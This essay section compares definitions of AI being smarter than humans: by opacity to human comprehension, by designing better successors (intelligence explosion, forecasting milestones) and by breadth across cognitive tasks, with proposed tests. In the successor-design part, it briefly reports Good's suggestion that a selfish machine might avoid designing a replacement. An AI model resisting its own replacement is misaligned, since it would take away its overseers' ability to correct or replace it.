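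In the strictest sense, people cannot follow thinking if they still can't understand it after a good explanation and as much time as they need. The eleventh-century householder could probably learn how an air conditioner works, whereas a chimpanzee couldn't. LessWrong leaves open whether a superintelligence could do things that we would be equally unable to understand.

Understanding is harder to test than prediction. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) uses a list of abilities drawn up by the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why a result occurred can follow an explanation and give it in her own words. She can also say what would have happened under slightly different conditions, and explain a slightly different result. The last two abilities are the better test, because she could demonstrate the first two largely from memory.

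Someone can check every step of a computation without understanding it. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan who has checked every calculation in a huge computer simulation. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next. She may still not realise that the first fact helps explain the second, or know what would have happened if one of the calculations had gone wrong.

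A deadline can cause any of these failures even when the thinking is simple. A program that trades shares in a thousandth of a second is too fast for a person to check, even if it follows a rule a child could understand. If "cannot follow" only means "cannot follow in time", the comprehension definition is a version of the speed definition.

### Things that are hard to follow but not clever

Many things are hard to follow without being intelligent. Nobody can predict random noise, and an encrypted shopping list looks like noise to anyone without the key. A programmer can take a program that adds two numbers and fill it with so many meaningless names and unnecessary jumps that a colleague needs a week to work out what it does.

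Computer science gives a more general reason not to treat unpredictability as intelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy equates the unpredictability of AI with cognitive uncontainability and connects it with Rice's theorem. According to this theorem, no single method can determine for every possible program whether it will behave in a particular way, such as producing a given output. The theorem applies to programs in general, including unintelligent ones.

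The definition therefore has to require that a system outperform people because of thinking they can't follow. Suppose a company has a chess program that beats everyone and works by a method its engineers understand. If the company scrambles the code, the program will be successful and hard to follow, but no smarter than before. A fair test should start from the clearest available account of how a system works, so that nobody can make the system look smarter by hiding its method.

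Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a particular time if she doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning everything relevant to knowing whether and why it works. The process is *essentially* opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. He argues that most scientific simulations involve calculations too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. The individual steps can be simple, but a person doing one addition per second without sleep would need about 32,000 years to do a trillion.

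Beisbart objects that Humphreys doesn't make clear which elements are relevant, and that opacity involves more than not knowing the steps. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. One of his examples is HadCM3, a British climate model that projected a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know its equations and starting conditions, and gather good evidence that the computer solved the equations correctly. But Beisbart argues that they would find it extremely difficult to infer how the projection would change if the model treated clouds differently.

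The climate model is a serious problem for the comprehension definition. It can make projections that no unaided person could, and people struggle to answer the questions that would show they really understand its results. Yet few people would call it smarter than a climate scientist. Requiring superior success excludes noise and shopping lists, but not this model.

A defender might reply that simple steps can add up to intelligence. A single neuron isn't intelligent, and the brain's intelligence may lie in how its neurons work together. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine can't be intelligent because each of its operations is simple, but it doesn't explain why the climate model shouldn't count.

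Letting the humans use general-purpose computers would help more. Climate scientists could then write their own program to do what HadCM3 does, using equations they understand. If people with the same computing power as an AI couldn't match it or write down a method that would, there would be a better case that the AI's success came from thinking they couldn't follow.

This condition would also exclude Deep Blue, because IBM's engineers understood how it searched for moves even though they couldn't predict its moves. That is awkward for a definition so often illustrated with chess, but probably acceptable. AI systems that learn their methods from data are better candidates, because their developers never had to write those methods down.

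### Whose comprehension counts

What people can follow depends on their training and tools. A first-year physics student may be lost in a lecture she would find easy three years later. The club player could predict the champion much better with the help of a strong chess program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the way a printer binds a book is opaque to some people. Humphreys's definition allows for these differences by specifying a person and a time, and San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees.

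An AI could therefore stop being smarter than us without changing, because people had studied it. Strong players have already learned from chess programs. A defender of this definition can accept this, since "smarter than us" is a comparison, and a runner stops being faster than her rival if the rival improves enough. But anyone running a test has to specify the observers, their preparation and their tools before it starts.

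An independent panel might choose 50 research problems from several fields, all with answers it could verify. Leading specialists would work on them with general-purpose computers but without access to the AI. To pass the first part of the test, the AI would have to solve at least twice as many as the best specialist in each field.

For each problem that only the AI solved, a separate team would explain the solution as clearly as it could. The specialists would study the explanation for 100 hours, then answer questions about altered versions of the problem. The AI might pass the second part if, on at least half of these problems, the specialists did no better than colleagues who had seen only the AI's answer. A separate team would write the explanations so that the AI couldn't pass just by explaining itself badly.

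A pass would show only that leading specialists, with this much help, had failed to understand the AI's thinking. It wouldn't prove that people could never understand it, because a better explanation might still succeed, however many had failed before.

Measuring intelligence by humans' failure to understand could also penalize an AI system for explaining its ideas well. Suppose two systems make the same discoveries, but one is also an excellent teacher. On the strictest version of the comprehension definition, the poor teacher might count as smarter than us while the good teacher didn't, even though the good teacher could do everything the other could and more.

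A defender of this definition could say that an AI that explains its discoveries well is still smarter than us, because people couldn't have made them unaided. Similarly, a club player may understand a champion's explanation after one game and still lose the next. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the ability to produce discoveries the measure of intelligence, and difficulty of understanding a common side effect. That brings the definition much closer to Bostrom's idea of quality.

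The comprehension definition is easier to defend if its purpose is to identify systems that people would struggle to supervise. Someone who has to approve an AI's plan needs to know whether she can check it and understand the reasons for it. An AI that explains its plans well is less of a problem for her than one that explains them poorly, provided that its explanations are true.

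## Definition by successor design: building more capable AI than humans can

The successor definition judges a system by whether it can build more capable AI than humans can. People usually trace it to I. J. Good, although he defined machine superiority by breadth. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could also design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

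I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Some quotations leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

Good's definition requires much more than his argument needs. A machine that was bad at law and music but better than people at designing machines could start the same sequence. His earlier papers required less. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote only that a "good enough" machine could work on designing a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described how people might build such a machine. Engineers would build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby,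 and then, for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

Good also compared the machine with one person at a time. Large teams design computers, so a machine that was a better designer than any individual might still be worse than the team that built it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) instead describe an intelligence explosion as leading to systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". The successor definition also needs a group comparison, between the AI that a machine designs and the best AI that organised human researchers can design.

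In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument in numbered premises and showed that it works without any general notion of intelligence. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. His example is programming ability. Whether scientific or military ability would grow along with it is a separate question. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by contrast, takes the growing quantity to be the general intelligence of artificial agents. The successor definition goes further than Chalmers by treating design ability as what makes a system smarter than us, whatever else it can or can't do.

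### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are roughly these:

1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon.

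"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. A lack of the capacity itself isn't a defeater and would make the premise false.

Chalmers gives two arguments for his first premise, that there will be human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, to avoid a dispute about whether a machine could really think. In 2010 he thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised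 to see it within three decades.

The second premise depends on people creating AI by an *extendible method*, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy of a brain isn't a more intelligent one. Machine learning looks extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. An opponent could say that human intelligence is close to the highest possible level, or to the highest level we can create. Chalmers can't rule this out but finds it implausible, and it would be quite a coincidence if evolution had just reached the limit.

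The third premise is a stricter form of Good's argument. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designer by some proportion. If that makes it proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, it can create one more intelligent than itself by at least the same proportion. That system can do the same, and enough repetitions lead to AI++.

This reasoning depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption and perhaps the most promising one to attack. The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if each improvement leads to a smaller one, or if more intelligent systems aren't better designers. However, it would be enough for the thesis to hold for one kind of AI for a hundred generations.

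In its defence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability led one to design a computer and the other to design nothing important. The comparison isn't very convincing. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016) doubts that the ability to keep designing better machines is a single capacity, because much depends on what the designer already knows and what technology is available. Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection after studying tropical wildlife and reading Malthus. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine, but nobody around him could make strong boilers. Turing had similar advantages, so his achievements don't show how much design ability depends on intelligence alone. A fair comparison would give both designers the same knowledge and materials.

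### A test of design ability

In the formal version of his argument, Chalmers defines a function that gives the highest level of a capacity that a system is able to create. It becomes easier to measure with a limit on resources. Let C(x) be the capability of x, and let D(x) be the capability of the best system that x can design with a fixed amount of compute, data and time. A claim that x is good at designing AI could mean that x meets any of these conditions:

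- *Improving on itself:* x can design something more capable than x, so D(x) > C(x).
- *Outdesigning humans:* x can design something more capable than humans can with the same resources, so D(x) > D(humans).
- *Continuing alone:* x designs a more capable successor, which designs a more capable one in turn, and so on for several generations without human help.

The successor definition requires an AI to design more capable AI than humans can. Designing a system more capable than itself isn't enough, because by that test humans would count as smarter than themselves if they built a superintelligence. A weak AI could also pass that test. If human capability is 100, an AI with a capability of 20 could design one of 25 when human engineers with the same resources could have reached 120.

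A human-made system that can design better AI than humans can will usually be able to design something better than itself. If humans designed x with the resources the test allows, then C(x) can't be higher than D(humans). So if x designs a system that beats D(humans), that system also beats C(x). Good's argument relies on this step, which fails if the humans had more resources than the test allows. For example, a company might use a whole data centre for a year to build x, then give x a month and a tenth of the computers. x might then design a better system than any human team could with the same time and computers, but still not one as good as itself.

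The successor definition doesn't require an AI to keep designing better successors without human help. A system could design a more capable AI than humans can, yet be unable to improve the result. Human help is also hard to define, since any AI designer would start with papers, programs and chips that people made. A workable rule might let both the AI and the human designers use anything that existed on the starting date, but bar people from advising the AI, choosing among its ideas or repairing its mistakes after that.

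The test also needs a measure of capability. If "more capable" means better at nearly every cognitive task, the successor definition relies on the breadth definition for its measure. If it means better at designing more capable AI, the definition is circular. A panel can avoid this circularity by choosing a varied set of tasks in advance, though people may disagree about which tasks to include.

An independent panel could give the AI and a leading human research team the same computers, the same data and six months. The humans could use ordinary software but no AI systems, and the compute used to run the AI designer would count against its share. Each side would train a new system, and the panel would score both on hidden tasks. Luck affects training, so the panel might hold ten rounds with different human teams and require the AI's design to win at least nine. If the two sides were equally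 good, the AI would pass about once in 100 attempts. To test whether AI could continue this work alone, the panel would make each successor the designer in the next round.

Ten full-scale rounds would be extremely expensive. A panel could use small systems instead, although skill at designing small systems might not carry over to large ones. Small systems would also be safer, because a full-scale test over several generations would create the successors that people worry about.

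An AI that fails to design a more capable successor might not have tried, so failure is weaker evidence about its ability than success. Good's 1962 paper suggests that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine that would replace it, and that people could instead let it improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

Finally, the six-month deadline makes speed part of the test. A system that thinks like a good researcher but a thousand times faster would get the equivalent of 500 years of work, and might win for that reason alone. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a panel that agreed with him would have to limit the thinking time as well. A panel that only wanted to know who will design the next AI system would probably allow the speed advantage.

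### Gains from one generation to the next

A system can be better than humans at designing AI without starting an intelligence explosion. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability reaches about 2.6 times its starting level after ten generations (1.1¹⁰) and passes 100 times that level in the 49th. Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns in which the gain starts at 10% and halves each generation. Capability then levels off near 1.21 times its starting level, and almost half of the total gain comes in the first generation.

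The gains could also shrink more slowly. In the middle row of this table, each generation's gain is 10% divided by its generation number, so the first gains 10%, the second 5%, the third about 3.3%, and so on.

| Gain in successive generations | Capability after 10 generations | After 50 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.6 times | 117 times | Astronomically large |
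| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 times | 1.56 times | 2.1 times |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

The first system in any of these rows could satisfy the successor definition, and its first successor would look the same in all three. After two generations, an observer still couldn't tell the bottom two rows apart, even though capability in the middle row has no upper limit. Someone who proves that an AI is better than people at designing AI still needs a separate argument that superintelligence will follow.

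The length of each generation also matters. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones in less and less time. If the first generation takes two years and each designer works twice as fast as the one before, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on. Arithmetically, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, though physics would stop the process long before that. If each generation were 10% more capable than the last, capability would pass any finite level within those four years, but if the gains started at 10% and halved each time, it would level off at about 1.21 times its starting value.

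Even "2.6 times as capable" means little unless we know the scale. As Chalmers notes, if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player whose odds against a fixed opponent rise by 10% gains about 17 points. Ten such rises multiply her odds by 2.6 but take a rating of 2800 only to about 2966, a 6% increase. Both figures describe the same improvement, so we learn little from a growth rate unless we also know what the improved system can do.

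### Milestones for automating AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most detailed attempt to turn design ability into milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from *research taste*, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The table lists the model's milestones, with the wording for the automated coder taken from the group's August 2026 update.

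| Milestone | What the system can do | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | 5% of the project's compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | It can fully automate AI research and development, with research taste equal to the top human researcher's | 1% of compute, plus the 5% for coding |
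| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Its lead over the project's top researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one | The same as for a SAR |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Those of a large technology company, with three months to prepare |

An automated coder does only part of the work of designing AI. A superhuman AI researcher comes much closer to the successor definition, because a project that used one would have the research taste of a staff made up entirely of top researchers. That should be enough to design better AI than the project's present staff can, though perhaps not better than the whole field can. The ASI milestone, however, is defined by breadth of ability, so the model has to convert skill at AI research into general ability, a conversion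 the AI Futures Project calls very rough.

The group's earlier definitions relied more on speed and cost. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, published alongside its 2025 scenario, a superhuman coder or researcher had to do the job of the best human "but faster, and cheaply enough to run lots of copies". AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* gave numbers for the superhuman coder. Using 5% of its compute, the company had to be able to run 30 times as many agents as it had human research engineers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* explains that each agent had to finish a task in a thirtieth of the time, but did not necessarily have to think 30 times faster. A company with 100 engineers would therefore need 3,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer.

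The current definition of a superhuman AI researcher no longer includes either factor of 30 and requires only the productivity of the project's best researchers. The automated coder has largely replaced the superhuman coder as a milestone. The August update describes the older milestone as somewhat stronger, so forecasts for the two are not interchangeable.

The definition still includes cost, as a limit on compute. This limit makes sense in a forecast, because an AI researcher that needed all of a company's computers to run would leave none for experiments. It makes less sense as part of a definition of "smarter", since a human researcher doesn't become less intelligent when her salary goes up.

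The superintelligent AI researcher would be very hard to identify. To measure its lead over humans, the AI Futures Project imagines an endless supply of people like the project's researchers and asks how rare someone as good as the AI would be. It converts that rarity into standard deviations above the median, assuming a bell curve. If the top human is one in a thousand, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the AI must be three times as far above it, or about 9.3. Only about one researcher in 100 billion billion would be that good, so nobody could check the claim by comparing the AI with real people.

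The automated coder is more modest, but its definition depends on a choice that no company is likely to face. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how anyone would know that an automated coder had been built. The commenter suggested that AI might speed up development 10 or 100 times before a company could do without its engineers.

The forecasters therefore have to estimate which measurable result would correspond to the milestone. They originally used METR's time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that changing one assumption about the time-horizon trend could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The August update adds two other methods, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. One forecaster's median guess is that a 20-fold speed-up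 would correspond to an automated coder, while the full model gives a 32-fold speed-up. These guesses may be reasonable, but they fall far short of a threshold that two observers would agree on.

Reaching these milestones doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. In some of the simulations published in December 2025, AI went from superhuman AI researcher to ASI within months, but in others progress stalled until more compute became available.

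### Natural selection and search programs

Natural selection is an awkward case for the successor definition, because it produced human minds without having a mind of its own.

The limit on resources gives defenders of the successor definition a good reply. Good's 1962 paper describes a baby as the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. With the same six months and fixed supply of materials as the human team, natural selection might produce some slightly different bacteria, so it would fail the test badly.

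This reply doesn't exclude artificial evolution, in which a program makes many variants of an AI system, keeps the best and repeats the process. Such a program could get through generations far faster than living things do. Chalmers regards artificial evolution as a possible route to AI that people could probably extend. He excludes natural selection from his own argument by requiring a more direct mechanism of "creation", but this settles the question only by stipulation.

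A better reply is to ask how well the process uses information. An editor's note to Ashby (1956), *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, says that a highly intelligent device uses information efficiently to achieve a high degree of appropriate selection. Natural selection is very inefficient in this sense, because an organism that dies young leaves no record of what went wrong. A good researcher can learn from one failed experiment to skip the next ten. An evolutionary program that beat human researchers with the same compute, data and time would be hard to call inefficient. A defender would then have to accept that the program was smarter than the researchers, even if it was only a few pages of code.

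Narrow search programs raise a similar problem. Suppose a program tries thousands of ways to arrange the parts of an AI system and finds one that works better than anything its engineers had thought of. The engineers chose the parts, the scoring rule and the training method. The program could design nothing without those choices, so its discovery is an achievement of humans using a tool. It would fail the panel's test, which requires designing a complete system from the same starting materials as the human team.

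A narrow system that passed the whole test would be a harder case. Chalmers notes that, in principle, a system far below human level overall could improve itself or design better systems, and so start a process that leads to superintelligence. His example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a self-improving system that nobody had built when Chalmers was writing. He doubts that such systems will exist in practice, and his clearest example of designers who could start the process is humans. If *Conscious Entities* is right that invention depends on a lot of background knowledge, a system that passed would probably have to know a great deal about computing, at least.

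A system that could design more capable AI than humans can, but couldn't hold a conversation, would still count as smarter than us under the successor definition. A defender of the definition might accept this because people would no longer be the best designers of AI, which matters whatever else the system can't do. But "better than us at designing AI" would describe the situation just as well, without implying that the system was also good at law or music.

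## Definition by breadth: outperforming humans at nearly every cognitive task

Under the breadth definition, a system is smarter than humans if it outperforms them at nearly every cognitive task, regardless of how it thinks. The best-known version is Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He leaves open how such an intellect would work and whether it would be conscious. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it can't do anything else. Recent bills and the 2025 public statement against building superintelligence use similar wording.

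A system could meet this definition by thinking very fast, by thinking in ways nobody can follow, or by looking up answers in an impossibly large table. It might even be mediocre at designing AI, since that is only one cognitive task among many.

The definition leaves "greatly exceeds", "virtually all" and "domains of interest" undefined, and researchers have interpreted them very differently.

### An average over every possible task

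*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a job. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. The agent starts without knowing the rules and has to learn them from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats.

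Their formal measure adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
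- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this preference for simplicity with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people say 10 when asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong.

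Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It does superbly in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and badly almost everywhere else. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because it would earn some reward in most environments.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run for ever, and no general method can identify every program that does. Legg and Hutter say clearly that they are offering a definition and not a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a test from it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledge that this isn't straightforward.

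The weights are also open to dispute. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski say they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and they point out that people disagree about what "simple" means. Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. There are infinitely many environments but only finitely many below any given level of complexity, so if the weights have a finite total, the most complex environments must together get very little. But the weights needn't halve with every extra bit of description. They also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. If the weights do halve with each bit, a language that describes chess in 10 fewer bits than another gives it 1,024 times as much weight.

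Nobody knows how well people would score, which is an even bigger problem for a definition of "smarter than us". Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would do much better than some learning algorithms. Few people would call an algorithm smarter than its inventor if it outscored her mostly by doing well in environments that no person will ever encounter.

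### Google DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, a June report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) instead set a threshold in terms of human work. Legg and Hutter are among the report's 14 authors, but it uses the universal measure only as a rough picture of a continuum. Human-level AGI is somewhere along it, ASI is much further on, and AIXI is at the far end. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score but that no computer could run.

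Under one definition by breadth, an AGI is a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI has to outperform large groups of experts in virtually all areas of human activity. Given a single problem, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on it for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

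If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, the humans put in 200,000 person-years of work and the ASI gets one year. The ASI has to beat the best result the group could achieve however the group organised itself, even if its best approach would be to hand the problem to its most brilliant member.

Genewein and colleagues fix the date of the technology because better tools make people more capable and would otherwise keep raising the threshold. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by inventing one and asking it to do the task. They don't think people could do that in ten years with 2010 technology. Bostrom had a similar reason for fixing his human and civilization baselines at about their 2014 levels.

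If the human baseline is fixed at a past date, a system in 2040, for example, might easily beat the experts of 2010 without beating the experts of 2040, who would have much better tools. That doesn't matter much if the aim is to mark a large step in capability, but testing whether people can still keep up requires comparing the system with people who have current tools.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a different definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They reject it partly because it sets a higher threshold, perhaps much higher if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities. Readers may also be tempted to conclude from it that people would have no role left, when somebody would still have to use the system to produce things that humans want.

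However, the rejected definition would be much easier to test. A panel could give the system some problems to solve alone and others to solve with a human team, then compare the results. Testing the chosen definition would mean giving 20,000 experts computers from 2010 and waiting ten years, which nobody is going to do.

Famous open problems might provide a partial test of the report's own threshold. If a large field has worked on a problem for more than ten years without solving it, there is a human result to compare against. A system that solved several such problems within a year would clearly have beaten the field. If it failed, the result would be closer to a draw. The method only works in subjects like mathematics, where people agree on what is unsolved and what would solve it, and not for work like teaching a class or running a hospital, which has no list of open problems.

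### Levels and profiles

In 2023 Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that separates how well a system performs from how broad its abilities are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale's six levels.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
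| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Each level has a narrow version and a general one. Deep Blue was a narrow Virtuoso, and a general system at level 5 would be an ASI. *From AGI to ASI* sets a higher threshold than level 5, because it compares the system with large groups instead of individuals.

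The levels give little guidance on which tasks to include. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), argues that a lack of empirical grounding makes progress hard to discuss, and proposes a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) had already provided such a list and scored two systems on it. Its psychometric definition of AGI, mentioned earlier, uses adapted human tests to compare an AI with a well-educated adult. The list's ten domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, and each is worth up to 10 points.

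| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

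Both systems are now old, but the table still shows that a total score can obscure large differences between abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person with that profile would have a serious neurological condition, and nobody would describe her as 57% of an educated adult. Aguilera Briones points out that the theory of human abilities is independent of AI, but the choice of how to adapt and weight the tests for machines is not.

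A different kind of average would give a very different score. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, combines ten abilities with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them and so penalises lopsided systems. A single zero makes the result zero, so on the table's figures GPT-5 would fall from 57% to 0%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares a range of averages that penalise weak domains to different degrees. The ten separate scores are more informative than any average, because neither 57% nor 0% is a good description of a system that could do much of an accountant's work but would forget her clients overnight.

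### Skill and the ability to acquire it

All these tests measure what a system can do, regardless of the knowledge and training it needed. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill is only the output of intelligence. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has seen. A developer with unlimited training data can get a high score on almost any fixed task, but the resulting system may fail when the task changes.

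Suppose two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000. They get the same mark on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is much more intelligent.

A defender of the breadth definition can reply that someone who loses her job to an AI doesn't care how many examples it learned from. This is a good reply for tasks the system can already do, but efficient learning matters more when examples are few, as in the first weeks of a new disease. Still, a broad enough set of tasks would include some that require quick learning, and the general column of Morris's scale already requires the ability to learn new skills. The breadth definition can therefore include Chollet's kind of intelligence as one ability among many, though he would say this misses his point.

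The SuperARC test, from Hector Zenil's team at King's College London, is closer to Chollet's view. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026) treats the ability to compress data as a necessary part of understanding it. The laws of motion, for example, take up far less space than a table of the planets' past positions and also predict future ones.

For the main results, each system had to produce formulas that reproduced 100 short sequences of zeros and ones. A correct answer earned most if it found a real pattern. It earned at most a tenth as much if it only listed the positions of the ones, and at most a hundredth if it copied out the sequence. The score is

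φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers of each type, and each δ is a number from 0 to 1 that rises with how well those answers compress the sequences. ChatGPT-4.5 listed the positions every time, with a δ₂ of 0.419, and so scored 0.042. This was the highest score of any language model. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 got all 100 sequences wrong and scored zero. The team's own method, which searches for short programs that generate a sequence, has a perfect score of 1.

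Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from AGI and that newer versions have often got worse at this kind of reasoning. The results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The perfect score is guaranteed by design, because the team uses the same method to measure complexity. The newest models scored nothing, which is strange because copying would have earned them something. They may have attempted real formulas and made small mistakes, which score lower than copying on this test. The models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers, but the team excluded those results because it thought the models had memorised formulas for them. A model that could write and run code might also do far better by searching for short programs itself.

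SuperARC can't show whether an AI is smarter than humans, because the table of results has no human scores. The SuperARC team doesn't necessarily expect people to do well on the test. It also accepts that a system could excel at it while having no common sense or social intelligence.

### Certifying "nearly every task"

The abilities of current systems are still very uneven. Among recent achievements of AI, Genewein and colleagues list OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a run that found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. They also say that today's models have clear limitations in continual learning (learning new things after training, as mathematicians routinely do when a colleague teaches them something), robust planning, and tasks with very long inputs.

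A system with uneven abilities meets the breadth definition only when its weakest abilities catch up. Genewein and colleagues expect even the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks for this reason. The breadth definition may therefore be a late warning, since a system could be far better than people at finding security flaws for years before anyone could certify it as better at nearly everything.

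Certification would also take a lot of testing. An independent panel could draw 300 tasks at random from a published catalogue of cognitive work and keep the selection secret. The system would do each task against a leading specialist with the same time and budget, and graders would mark the results blind. If the system clearly won on at least 292 tasks, the panel could be 95% confident that it would win on at least 95% of the catalogue. Testing it against the large expert groups in *From AGI to ASI* would cost far more.

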